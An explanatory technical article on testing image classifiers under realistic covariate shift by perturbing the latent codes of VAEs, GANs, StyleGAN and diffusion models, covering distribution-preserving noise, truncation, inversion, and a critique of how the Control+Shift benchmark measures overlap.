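# Using the latent spaces of generative models to test how vision systems handle realistic distribution shift

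## What are latent spaces and distribution shift, and why use one to test for the other?

A vision system takes an image or a 3D scan and returns a label, such as "stop sign", or a set of labelled boxes. Most current systems are neural networks, which developers train on a large collection of labelled examples and then test on examples held back from the same collection. A high score is good evidence that the system will work on more images of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that it will work on the images it will receive in use, which come from other cameras, other places and later years.

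Latent-space testing is one way to find out how much that difference reduces a vision system's accuracy. The tester takes a generative model, a network trained to produce new images that resemble a given collection, and alters the list of numbers from which it builds each image. This list is the latent code, and the set of all such codes is the latent space. The altered code produces a new picture that should still look like a photograph, and the tester checks whether the classifier or detector being tested (the model under test) still gets it right.

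### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on later. *Machine Learning Q and AI* (Raschka, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter that, once installed, receives messages that are much longer than those it was trained on and come from a different time zone. If length and time zone relate to spam exactly as before, this is a covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x, stays the same.

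Now suppose the messages look the same as before, but spammers have changed their strategy, so features that used to indicate honest mail now indicate spam. This change in p(y|x) is called concept shift (Raschka calls it concept drift). It is harder to deal with because a model trained on the old labels learns a relationship between features and spam that no longer holds.

Latent-space tests deal with covariate shift, in which the mix of images changes but the correct label for any given image does not. A stop sign in fog is still a stop sign, and the tests check whether a classifier still labels it as one. Some restriction on the kind of shift is unavoidable. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows why with an extreme case. If every cat were a "dog" from tomorrow and the pictures stayed the same, nothing in the pictures would reveal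 the change, so no classifier could adapt. The textbook also describes a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the frame, a kind of picture missing from its training set.

### From a code to an image

The generator is the part of a generative model that turns a latent code z into an image. To make a new image, one draws z from a simple distribution called the prior and runs the generator on it. The prior is nearly always a standard normal, in which each number in the code comes independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Four kinds of generative model recur in the testing literature, and each gets its generator in a different way.

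An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image x into a shorter code z, and the decoder, which serves as the generator, rebuilds an image x̂ from z. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, but does not constrain codes that no training image produced. The codes can therefore form isolated clusters with large empty regions between them, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes. Shirvani (2026) notes in *Image Generation Models* that a code picked at random from an early autoencoder often decoded to a meaningless picture.

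The variational autoencoder (VAE) fixes this. Its encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a random draw, z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. Training also adds a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, equal to ½ Σ(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1), which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. The penalty pulls the clusters towards the centre until they overlap, while the reconstruction error keeps different images distinguishable. A random draw from the prior then usually decodes to a sensible image. The drawback is that images come out blurry, because where several pixel values are plausible, squared error is smallest at their average.

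A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator maps random codes to images, and the discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and scores each as real or fake. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's scoring and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator scores its images as real. After training, only the generator is useful. GAN images tend to be sharper than those of a VAE, and the codes can be very short. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used a GAN with a code of 128 numbers to test a classifier whose input has 150,528 pixel values. But training is unstable, and it sometimes ends with many codes giving nearly the same image. A GAN also has no encoder to turn an existing photograph into a code, so a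 tester who wants to start from a real picture has to build a way to do this.

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to an image until only noise is left. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, so coarse structure appears before fine detail. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with generators that produce an image in a single pass, which are faster but harder to steer. If the removal steps add no fresh randomness, a given starting noise always leads to the same image, so the noise can serve as the latent code. This code can contain as many numbers as the image itself, which is 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Some systems, such as Stable Diffusion, remove the noise in a compressed space and then decode the result. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) calls diffusion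 the driving force behind today's best generative systems, although much of the testing literature still relies on VAEs and GANs.

Many generators of all these kinds also accept a class label or a text prompt alongside the latent code. This is important for testing because it gives the tester an intended label for an image that nobody has labelled.

### Control against realism

Before generative models were good enough, anyone measuring the effect of covariate shift had two sources of test data. One was a program that blurs, rotates or adds noise to existing images, or that renders artificial scenes. The programmer sets the strength of the shift and so knows it exactly, but the images are less realistic. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test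 images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

The alternative is to collect real photographs from somewhere else. These are certainly realistic, but nobody can say how far they lie from the training data, and they usually differ from it in several ways at once. Photographs from a second city may show different weather and cars and come from different cameras, so a fall in accuracy can't be attributed to any one of these differences. The textbook describes a similar problem outside vision. A start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men took its healthy samples from university students. Sick and healthy samples were easy to tell apart, but the two groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet, exercise and drinking.

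Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, describe a discrepancy between how controllable a shift is and how realistic the images are, and they propose generative models as a way around it. The tester sets a numerical distance to move the latent codes, and the generator turns the new codes into images that look like photographs. However, a distance in latent space may not match any difference that matters to a driver or a doctor. The quality of the test images also depends on the generator's training set as well as its design.

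### The papers of 2018

The idea did not begin as a way of measuring shift. It grew out of research on adversarial examples, images to which someone has added a faint pattern of pixel changes computed to make a classifier err. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2018, objected that a classifier is unlikely to meet such patterns in use, and that they reveal little about how it decides. They searched among latent codes instead. They trained a GAN, then a separate network, the inverter, that maps an image x back to a code I(x). Their natural adversarial example is the image G(z*), where G is the generator and z* is the code closest to I(x) whose image receives a different prediction:

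z* = argmin ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x),

with f standing for the classifier. On handwritten digits the resulting changes were changes to pen strokes. Fading the vertical stroke of a 5, for instance, led one network to read it as a 3.

The distance to the nearest failure also served as a score, and calculating it required no labels. The average distance was 1.61 for a network with 98.71% test accuracy and 1.24 for a classifier with 90.45%. Across 80 digit classifiers, average distance rose with accuracy.

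However, the definition requires the prediction to change without requiring the true class to stay the same. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues altered photographs of churches until a classifier labeled them "tower". Some of the successful changes sharpened the roof or narrowed the building, and others turned a tree into a tower. If the altered picture contains a new tower, the label "tower" is not obviously a mistake. Zhao and colleagues state their assumption that small changes preserve the true class, and acknowledge that larger ones sometimes do not.

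*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) uses human judgement to define adversarial examples. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image x for which o(x) ≠ f(x), where o(x) is the label a person would give and f(x) is the classifier's label. The image doesn't have to be close to an existing one. In the paper's example, an attacker could put stickers on an existing stop sign, but could also make a new sign, with a different font and size, that people still read easily but a classifier misclassifies.

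To produce such images, they used a GAN that takes a class as well as a code. An optimiser started from a random code and adjusted it until the classifier misclassified the image. Its objective also included terms to keep the code near its starting point and to keep a separate classifier in agreement with the intended class. Five crowd workers then labelled or rejected each image, and the majority vote counted as the truth.

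The targets included two digit classifiers with mathematical guarantees against small pixel changes. For changes of up to 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the guarantees meant that an attacker could fool the first classifier on at most 35.0% of images and the second on at most 5.8%. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 misclassified images per digit, and people confirmed the intended digit in 86.6% of them for the first classifier and 88.8% for the second. For the digit 1, the figures were only 48.3% and 57.3%. These results don't contradict the guarantees, which didn't cover images generated from scratch, but they show that a guarantee against small pixel changes is little assurance that a classifier will correctly label new images of the same class.

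Researchers still use searches of this kind. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) applies evolutionary search to populations of GAN codes.

### Average accuracy and single failures

Friedman and Chowers used latent spaces differently from the papers of 2018. They trained classifiers on images whose codes came from a restricted region of the latent space, then tested them on images from other regions at increasing distances. They drew the test codes at random instead of searching for errors. Accuracy fell as the shift grew for every classifier trained only on the restricted region, even where the images looked much the same.

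Maryam and colleagues searched for individual failures. Their program starts from a seed, an image with a known label that the classifier gets right. It repeatedly alters the image's latent code, keeping the changes that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the correct label relative to the other labels. It stops at the first error or after 250 rounds. In a test on a digit classifier with 99.46% accuracy, using a VAE as the generator and the larger of two step sizes, the search found a misclassified image from all 99 usable seeds.

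The two figures are compatible because accuracy measures performance on typical images, while the search was designed to find atypical ones, with up to 250 rounds to find each. The number of failures found depends on the number of rounds allowed, the step size and the generator, so it does not measure how often the system will fail in use. An accuracy curve does give a rate, but only for the distribution of codes that the tester chose, and accuracy can stay high even when the system fails seriously on codes that random sampling rarely draws.

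### Valid, label-preserving and realistic

Both uses depend on knowing the right answer for a new image. Software testers call the difficulty of determining that answer the oracle problem. The usual solution is to change a seed and assume that its label still applies. Three properties determine how informative a failure on the resulting image is.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task. For an animal classifier, a sharp picture of a cat is valid, but a picture of a car is not. Ordinary software often checks for invalid inputs. A square-root function, for example, can reject a negative number. An image classifier accepts any array of the right size, so it returns the name of an animal even when given the car, and a test that doesn't check validity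 would wrongly record this as a failure.

A changed input is label-preserving if people still place it in the class of its seed. Riccio and Tonella ran several test generators on house-number photographs, always starting from a 5. One altered image was still a valid house number, but their human assessors read it as a 1. A test that keeps the label 5 would count a classifier's correct answer of 1 as an error and a wrong answer of 5 as correct. In an accuracy curve, such label changes can make a model look more fragile than it is, or occasionally more robust.

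An input is realistic if it looks like something the camera or sensor could have recorded. Riccio and Tonella distinguish this from validity using the example of a digitally edited dog, which people may still recognise as an animal even though the picture looks extremely unnatural. A photo of a car, by contrast, is realistic but invalid as input for an animal classifier. If the classifier fails on the edited dog, it disagrees with human observers, which may be reason enough to fix it. To argue that the system would fail in the same way in deployment, a tester also needs a realistic image and some evidence that similar scenes occur.

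## Why should a change in latent space give a plausible image?

Changing pixel values can turn a photograph into a picture that no camera would record. Changing the latent code should be less likely to do this, because developers train the generator to turn codes drawn from the prior into images that resemble the training photographs. If the training has worked, nearly every code that is likely under the prior gives a plausible image. So if a tester changes one of these codes into another that is just as typical of the prior, the new image should also be plausible.

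*Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) uses a separate generator Gᵢ for each class i, so the choice of generator determines the image's label. It assumes that when a code z follows the standard normal prior, the image Gᵢ(z) follows the distribution of real images of class i. Under this assumption, perturbed codes should give plausible images if they still follow the prior. A tester can guarantee that they do with a formula, but no formula guarantees that the generator has learned the distribution of real images.

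### The length of a typical code

Under a standard normal prior, the most probable single code is all zeros, but a random draw almost never comes close to it. The square of each number in the code averages 1, so a code of d numbers has a squared length near d. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) gives the average length as about √(d − ½). The spread around this average hardly depends on d, so when d is large, nearly all codes lie in a thin shell around the centre. In 100 dimensions, the average length is about 10, and roughly two thirds of draws fall between 9.3 and 10.7.

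Suppose a tester adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each number in a 100-number code of length 10. The noise has a length of about 5. In so many dimensions, it is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the code, so by Pythagoras's theorem the new length is √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2. The prior produces a longer code only about once in 20 draws. With 512 numbers, a common code size, the same noise raises the length from 22.6 to 25.3, which the prior exceeds only about once in 10,000 draws. The generator has had almost no training on codes like that, so there is no longer a reason to expect a plausible image.

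Blending two codes instead produces a shorter one. Halfway along the straight line between two independent codes in 100 dimensions, the length drops to about 7.1. *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces* (2017) shows that this is unavoidable. At a fraction t of the way along the line, the variance of each number is multiplied by 1 + 2t(t − 1), which is less than 1 except at the two ends.

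### Noise that preserves the distribution

The remedy is to shrink the code a little before adding the noise:

z' = √(1 − e²)·z + e·n,

where n is a fresh draw from the standard normal and e is a number between 0 and 1. Each number in z' has variance (1 − e²) + e² = 1, and a sum of independent normal variables is itself normal, so z' follows the prior exactly. To keep the ratio of noise to code used above, set e to about 0.45. A code of length 10 then shrinks to 8.9, and noise of length 4.5 brings it back to 10.

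Buzhinsky and colleagues write the same rule as (z + εn)/√(1 + ε²), which matches the formula above when e² = ε²/(1 + ε²). They wanted a rule that preserves the distribution, changes almost nothing when ε is small, and gives a fresh draw when ε is very large. More noise therefore makes the images less like the seed, but no stranger, until the result is another random image of the same class. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) extends the idea to any weighted sum of codes. For standard normal codes, this means dividing the sum by the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

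Distribution-preserving noise therefore creates no distribution shift by itself, because the perturbed images, taken together, have the same distribution as the generator's ordinary output. A tester who wants a shift has to create it another way, for instance by training the classifier on only one region of the latent space, as Friedman and Chowers did.

The guarantee also applies only to noise drawn at random. A search for noise n that makes a classifier fail can keep the code at exactly the right length and still end up in a small part of the shell that random draws almost never reach. Buzhinsky and colleagues partly address this by limiting how unlikely the noise may be, which for normal noise means limiting its length.

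The evidence on how much the length of a code matters in current generators seems contradictory at first. Meral and colleagues studied the autoencoders used in recent image generators, which represent an image as a grid of low-dimensional codes. When they gave each code the length of the code at the same position in another image of the same class, the decoded image barely changed. When they kept the length and swapped the direction, the image changed almost as much as if they had replaced the whole code. However, *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* (2026) restores every new code to its original length on the grounds that generative models are highly sensitive to it. *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (2025) also warns that image quality tends to fall as the length departs from its usual value.

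These findings probably apply to different cases. Meral and colleagues tested only the decoder, and they swapped lengths between real images, so every length they tried was ordinary. The warnings concern diffusion models and lengths outside the usual range. Preserving the length has no downside for a tester, but it can't be relied on to make an image plausible, because most of the content is in the direction.

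### StyleGAN's successive spaces

Many testers use StyleGAN, a GAN design that Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. StyleGAN has several latent spaces, and the argument from the prior applies more strongly to some than to others.

Generation starts with a code z of 512 normally distributed numbers, in a space called Z. A small mapping network turns z into another 512 numbers, w, in a space called W. Each layer of the image-building network applies its own learned linear transformation to w. The results, called style parameters, set the strength of the visual features in that layer. When Karras and colleagues copied the styles of some layers from one face to another, styles from the coarsest layers carried over pose, face shape and eyeglasses, while those from the finest layers carried over mainly the colour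 scheme.

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) proposed editing the style parameters directly and named the space of these parameters StyleSpace, or S. In StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, a generator of 1024 by 1024 pixel images has 9,088 style parameters. Some researchers use another space, W+, in which each of the 18 layers receives its own w, for a total of 9,216 numbers.

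The reason for having so many spaces is disentanglement. A latent space is perfectly disentangled if each number in the code controls a single visual attribute, such as hair colour. Wu and colleagues also measure completeness, the degree to which each attribute depends on a single number. Both properties help a tester who changes one number know what has changed in the picture.

Karras and colleagues explain why Z can't be fully disentangled on typical data. In their example, the faces in a training set vary in masculinity and hair length, but none are long-haired men. If Z had one straight axis for each attribute, some draws from the prior would combine "male" with "long hair", and the generator would have to produce faces unlike any in the training set. Training instead bends the relationship between codes and attributes until no code in Z produces the missing combination. The axes are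 then no longer straight, and moving along one changes several attributes at once. W doesn't have to follow any fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending.

To measure the difference, Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces, labelled them with 40 attribute classifiers and tested how well individual numbers in each code predicted individual attributes. On a scale from 0 to 1, disentanglement was 0.31 in Z, 0.54 in W and 0.75 in S. Completeness rose more steeply, from 0.21 to 0.57 to 0.87. Chen, Weissl and Stocco chose S for their test generator in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) because of these scores, but noted that perfect disentanglement is not attainable in practice.

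But a tester can't write down the distribution of w or of the style parameters, so the better-disentangled spaces have no equivalent of the noise formula. W may also contain regions that no z maps to, and Karras and colleagues found signs of them. They measured how quickly the image changes along a path between two codes. For a conventional generator, measuring along the whole path in Z or only at its ends gave nearly the same value, 412.0 and 415.3. For StyleGAN in W, the value was 234.0 along the whole path and 195.9 at the ends. Images changed more smoothly in W overall, but less smoothly between the codes that the mapping network produced than at those codes. A tester who moves from Z to W or S therefore has more control over what changes but less reason to expect a plausible image.

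### Truncation

When generated images look poor, the usual response is to pull their codes towards the average. Truncation replaces w with

w' = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where w̄ is the average of w over many random draws and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. At ψ = 1 nothing changes. At ψ = 0 every code becomes w̄, which in a face generator gives a kind of average face.

Karras and colleagues attribute the gain in quality to the training data. Unusual images are rare in any collection, so the generator has few examples to learn from and renders them badly. Truncation moves codes away from those regions and towards regions where it had more. It also reduces variety, because it multiplies the difference between any two codes by ψ. At ψ = 0.5, the codes for all the faces are half as far apart in W. For their own sample pictures, Karras and colleagues set ψ to 0.7 in the coarser layers only, which left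 fine detail unchanged, and they did not use truncation when measuring image quality.

Truncation works against the purpose of a robustness test because it first removes the unusual images, on which a classifier is most likely to fail. A classifier may therefore look more reliable on truncated images because they are easier. Without truncation, though, some of the failures will come from badly generated images. For this reason, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) treat ψ as a setting to tune in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*. Truncating toward a single average also works poorly when the training images fall into distinct groups, because the average may lie between them. *Multi-level Latent Space Structuring for Generative Control* (2022) takes the groups into account when truncating, and reports more realistic images with a much smaller loss of variety.

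### What the generator did not learn

Even when every code follows the prior, the images can only be as good as the generator. A generator that omits half of its training classes could still produce a plausible picture every time, and a tester looking at the pictures one by one would notice nothing wrong. Among the 500,000 faces that Wu and colleagues generated, very few wore a necktie. They left 9 of the 40 attributes out of their analysis because too few images had the attribute, or too few lacked it. Neckties may have been just as rare in the training photographs, so this doesn't prove that the generator had lost anything. Either way, random codes will almost never test a classifier on neckties, so a good score wouldn't show that the classifier handles them well.

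Other attributes are present but don't vary independently. Wu and colleagues looked for a single style parameter to control each of 26 facial attributes and found one for 16 of them. The remaining 10, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", were still mixed with other attributes. With two earlier editing methods, making the hair grey also added wrinkles or aged the rest of the face. The resulting pictures can still be plausible, because grey hair and wrinkles tend to occur together. But if a classifier then fails, the tester can't tell whether the hair or the wrinkles caused the failure.

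Diffusion models also raise the question of whether a small change to the code gives a small change to the image. Liang, Chen and Lai (2026) examined this in *Geometric Decoupling*, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, two text-to-image systems that turn noise into a compressed code before decoding it. In one experiment, they drew pairs of starting noises and moved gradually from one to the other along a curve that stays within the shell of typical lengths. They recorded how far the compressed code moved at each step, first with ordinary prompts and then with prompts for impossible or anomalous objects, such as a melting chair.

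With the unusual prompts, the compressed code travelled 18% further in total, although its start and end points were only about 4% further apart, so its path was less direct. Even with ordinary prompts, the largest step on a path was about twice the average step. These are distances between compressed codes, and a long step need not be visible in the image. Still, if a tester prompts a diffusion model for a condition that was rare or absent in its training data, equal steps in the starting noise may change the image by very unequal amounts.

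Autoencoder codes have a similar weakness. *Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation* (2025) blended the codes of pairs of face photographs in straight lines. The intermediate images were coherent when the two faces had the same structure and position in the frame, and often incoherent when they did not. *Probability Density Geodesics in Image Diffusion Latent Space* (Yu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model's estimate of how probable each code is to define distance, so that a route through probable codes counts as shorter than an equivalent one through improbable codes. The shortest route then tends to avoid improbable regions that a straight line might cross. However, the method depends on the model's estimate, so it can't reveal images to which the model assigns too low a probability.

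### Encoding a real photograph

So far the seed has been a generated image. Finding a code for a real photograph is called encoding or inversion, and the image generated from that code rarely matches the photograph exactly.

Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views*, ran into this problem when they tried to improve classifiers by averaging their predictions over several generated variations of each photograph. They used StyleGAN2 generators for faces, cats and cars. An encoder network estimated the latent code for each photograph, and 500 rounds of optimisation refined it, which took 30 to 45 seconds per image. Fine textures, ornate backgrounds and unusual poses were still lost. The reconstructed cars lacked the details that identify make and model, so Chai and colleagues had the classifier distinguish three body types instead of the dataset's 196 categories.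 Classifiers tended to be less accurate on the reconstructions than on the original photographs, even before any latent perturbation. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, accuracy dropped substantially.

Generators have improved a great deal since 2021, but the experiment shows why a tester also needs to run the classifier on the unaltered reconstruction. If a classifier gets a photograph right and its altered version wrong, the encoding may have caused the error, not the alteration. Buzhinsky and colleagues make this check by measuring accuracy on reconstructed images, and separately on newly generated ones, before they add any noise.

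A closer reconstruction can be less useful for testing because edits to it may look less natural. When Wu and colleagues optimised codes to match real photographs, they got the closest match in S, followed by W+ and then W. When they edited those codes, the results looked most natural in W, followed by W+ and then S. In the larger spaces, optimisation can match a photograph using a code unlike any that the generator normally uses. The image looks right, but changing the code produces artefacts. Wu and colleagues got a good compromise by training an encoder to find a starting code in S and then optimising it for only a few rounds.

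A tester can find the starting noise for a photograph by running a diffusion model's noise-removal process backwards. *There and Back Again* (2024) compared this recovered noise with true random noise and found that its neighbouring values were correlated and that patterns from the original image were still visible in it. The recovered noise is therefore not a typical draw from the prior. The formula for z' preserves the prior only if z already follows it, so the guarantee holds at best approximately for real photographs.

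The compressed codes that an autoencoder produces can be even further from a standard normal distribution. Meral and colleagues encoded 2,048 ImageNet photographs with three current autoencoders. For one of them, the codes of 16 numbers had an average length of 1.38 after the usual rescaling, compared with 3.94 for standard normal codes of the same size. In 16 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a length of about 2, so this apparently modest perturbation would be longer than the average code. Testers should therefore measure the codes before choosing a noise level.

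In systems like these, the decoder is trained on codes from the encoder, but the code for a new image comes from a separate generative model. *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (Fang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) compared codes from these two sources, using the Stable Diffusion autoencoder and a generative model called iMF. The two sets of codes differed only moderately, but the difference grew inside the decoder. By an early stage of decoding, a linear rule could tell them apart almost perfectly, scoring 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gap was smaller for the largest version of iMF than for the smallest.

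An autoencoder's success at rebuilding photographs is a poor guide to the quality of new images generated with it. Fang and colleagues paired 13 autoencoders with generative models of two sizes and scored both the rebuilt and the new images with FID, which measures how much the statistics of two sets of images differ. The two scores had a weak negative rank correlation, between −0.28 and −0.39. A much better guide came from adding noise to the code of a real photograph, having the generative model remove it, and decoding the result. When noise made up 80% of the mixture, the FID of these images had a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.99 with the FID of entirely new ones.

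The same procedure can also vary a real photograph, and the noise level determines how much of the original survives. A faithful reconstruction at zero noise is little evidence of image quality at higher noise levels, so a tester should check quality at the level the test uses. The decoder can also reduce image quality. When Fang and colleagues retrained only the decoder on these partly noised codes, the FID of new images from the smallest iMF model improved from 16.58 to 12.21, though plain reconstructions became somewhat less faithful.

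## How is a whole test set with a chosen shift strength built?

Noise that preserves the prior only gives more images of the same kind. To create a distribution shift of a chosen strength, a tester has to control how much the test images differ from the training images. Friedman and Chowers do this by choosing one latent region for the training images and others, further and further away, for the test images.

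They define the strength of the shift as

I = 1 − |train ∩ shifted| / |shifted|,

where "train" and "shifted" are the regions that the two distributions occupy and the bars stand for volume. If the test region lies wholly inside the training region, I is 0. If half of it lies outside, I is 0.5, and I approaches 1 as the overlap disappears. A normal distribution has no outer edge, so in that case the region is the set that contains 99% of the probability.

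The formula depends on which images can occur, not on how often they do. A test set made up only of night scenes has a shift strength of 0 if the training distribution covered night scenes, even very rarely, although most people would call that a shift. Friedman and Chowers accept this limitation and recommend the formula mainly for distributions that are spread almost evenly over their regions.

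### Three ways to move the test region

Friedman and Chowers used EDM, a type of diffusion model, as the generator and ran it without adding randomness during generation. One version of the data imitates CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with codes of 3,072 numbers. The other imitates ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, with codes of 12,288 numbers. It uses only ten of the thousand ImageNet classes, taking every hundredth one so that their meanings don't overlap. Each training set has 50,000 images and each test set 10,000, as in CIFAR-10. They generated training images only at the weakest setting of each shift, and test images at every setting.

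In the extend shift, the training region is half of a sphere in latent space. The test region starts as the same half and grows until it covers the whole sphere, at which point half of it is outside the training region and I is 0.5.

In the overlap shift, the test region is always half of the sphere, turned by an angle θ from the training half. The two halves share a fraction (π − θ)/π of their area. At 45 degrees, they share 135/180, or three quarters, so I is 0.25. At 90 degrees, the largest turn in the experiment, I is 0.5. The shared fraction depends only on the angle between the centres of the two halves, so the calculation is the same in 3 dimensions or 3,072.

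The truncation shift multiplies every code by a number R, which plays the same role as ψ in the truncation formula. Training images use R = 0.9, and test images use larger values, up to 1.1. R rather than I has to serve as the measure of strength, since I is already almost 1 at the smallest step, R = 0.95. The jump is so large because a ball of radius 0.95 in 3,072 dimensions has about 10⁷² times the volume of a ball of radius 0.9.

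### What happened to accuracy

Accuracy fell in all three shifts and in both versions of the data. Truncation seemed to have the largest effect.

Data augmentation, which alters training images at random, helped. The experiments used RandAugment, a standard package of such alterations, with its default settings. In the extend shift, all the tested classifiers started out more accurate and lost accuracy more slowly, but accuracy still dropped by around 10%.

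Training ResNet20, a small convolutional network, on twice as many images from the same region hardly slowed its loss of accuracy. When it was trained on images from the whole latent space, its accuracy did not fall at all. This second result is also a control for the overlap shift only. If turning the region had produced mislabelled or unrecognisable images, accuracy should have fallen for this network too.

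The classifier's design also affected robustness. Friedman and Chowers compared ResNet20, a convolutional network that applies the same filters across the whole image, with a vision transformer, an MLP-Mixer and a support vector machine, which build in fewer assumptions about images. ResNet20 was the most robust of the four. This may partly reflect scale, since transformers usually need far more than 50,000 training images to do well, so the ranking may not hold for large models.

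### Distance to the nearest training image

I can't be calculated from a finite set of images, because nobody knows the exact region they came from. As a substitute, Friedman and Chowers take each test image, find the closest training image, and average the distances:

D = (1/M) Σₓ min_y d(x, y),

where x runs over the M test images, y over the training images, and d is any measure of distance between two images. D needs no latent codes, so a tester could also calculate it for real photographs. It does depend on the size of the training set, because adding images can only bring the nearest one closer. Two values of D are therefore comparable only if the training sets are equally large.

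On the CIFAR-10 versions, the loss of accuracy was roughly proportional to D, and it grew more slowly with D for classifiers trained with augmentation. Friedman and Chowers found this dependence on D surprising because two pictures of the same kind of object can have very different pixel values, so a robust classifier should not get worse just because the nearest training image is further away.

Studies of other tasks disagree on how generally error rises with distance from the training data. *MIST* (2025) describes a neural network that estimates how strongly two variables depend on each other. Its error rose with the average distance to the ten nearest training examples, with a rank correlation of about 0.68. But *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports a counterexample from radar images. Based on nearest-neighbour distance inside the classifier,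 45% to 94% of one test set counted as outliers, depending on the network and the number of neighbours, yet the networks still classified these images very well on average. Distance is a reasonable warning sign, but a tester has to measure the loss of accuracy directly.

### How much the regions really overlap

To apply I to images, Friedman and Chowers assume that the generator is injective, meaning that two different codes never give the same image. This is a sound assumption for a diffusion model run without fresh randomness, and *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same property in a proof. Two different codes can still give images that look identical, though, because images count as different even if a single pixel differs by an invisible amount. Injectivity also preserves probabilities but not volumes. If codes are drawn evenly, I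 is the chance that a test code falls outside the training region, and the same chance applies to the images. The volumes that the images occupy can have a quite different ratio, because the generator may stretch one part of the latent space and compress another.

*Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (2023) deals with this by training the generator to keep distances between images correlated with distances between their latent codes. The method generates familiar and unfamiliar images from two separate latent regions to train a classifier to tell them apart, and the correlation is meant to carry that separation over to the images.

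A more serious problem is that *Control+Shift*, according to its appendix, does not draw codes evenly from half a sphere. For the overlap shift, it draws a random code z and moves it halfway along the sphere towards a fixed code t, the centre of the region. In 3,072 dimensions, z is nearly always within about 2 degrees of perpendicular to t, so the halfway point lies within about 1 degree of 45 degrees from t. The codes therefore form a thin ring around the centre. If the centre then turns by 45 degrees, the new codes lie about 60 degrees from the old centre, where there are practically no training codes, so the true value of I is close to 1, not 0.25. The angle still puts the test sets in the right order, but the formula (π − θ)/π applies to codes drawn evenly from half a sphere, not to the released images.

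The extend shift has the same problem. As θ grows, the ring moves away from the centre, from 45 degrees to 90, and leaves the training codes behind instead of adding new ones to them. (The formula printed in the appendix moves the codes the opposite way, but the text beside it makes the intention clear.)

Moving z halfway towards t is almost the same as applying the distribution-preserving noise formula to t with e at about 0.71. All the training images are thus variations on a single code. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, make it possible to guess what these variations have in common. They trained diffusion models of the EDM type and found that a simple linear formula predicts much of each generated image:

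x ≈ μ + Σ^(1/2) z,

where μ is the average training image and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how pixel values vary together. If this holds for the generator in *Control+Shift*, every training image contains the same faint pattern, the one that t produces, and turning the region replaces it with another. Nobody would notice the pattern in a single picture, but a classifier might come to depend on it. This would explain why doubling the number of images made no difference while training on the whole latent space did. It would also make the overlap shift rather unlike a change of city or season.

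### Equal steps, unequal changes

The same linear formula shows why distance in latent space is a poor measure of visible change. The training images vary along independent patterns, called principal components. Moving one unit in latent space along a pattern with variance λ changes the image by √λ. If one pattern has 10,000 times the variance of another, the same step along it changes the image 100 times as much.

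Wang and colleagues varied the starting noise for generated faces. Reducing it along the 50 patterns with the most variance turned the background plain grey, and increasing it along those patterns produced artefacts. Changing it along the 200 patterns with the least variance had almost no visible effect.

GANs have a similar problem. *Semantic and Geometric Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space* (2021) compared 600 pairs of face images and found that distance in StyleGAN's W+ space did not match perceptual distance as estimated by a neural network. In a VAE, whole regions can be unsuitable. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) defines "walls" as regions where no class has a probability above 0.9, and warns that random draws from the prior may often land where there is little real data. A tester whose test region crossed a wall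 would get ambiguous images and might mistake the resulting errors for a robustness problem.

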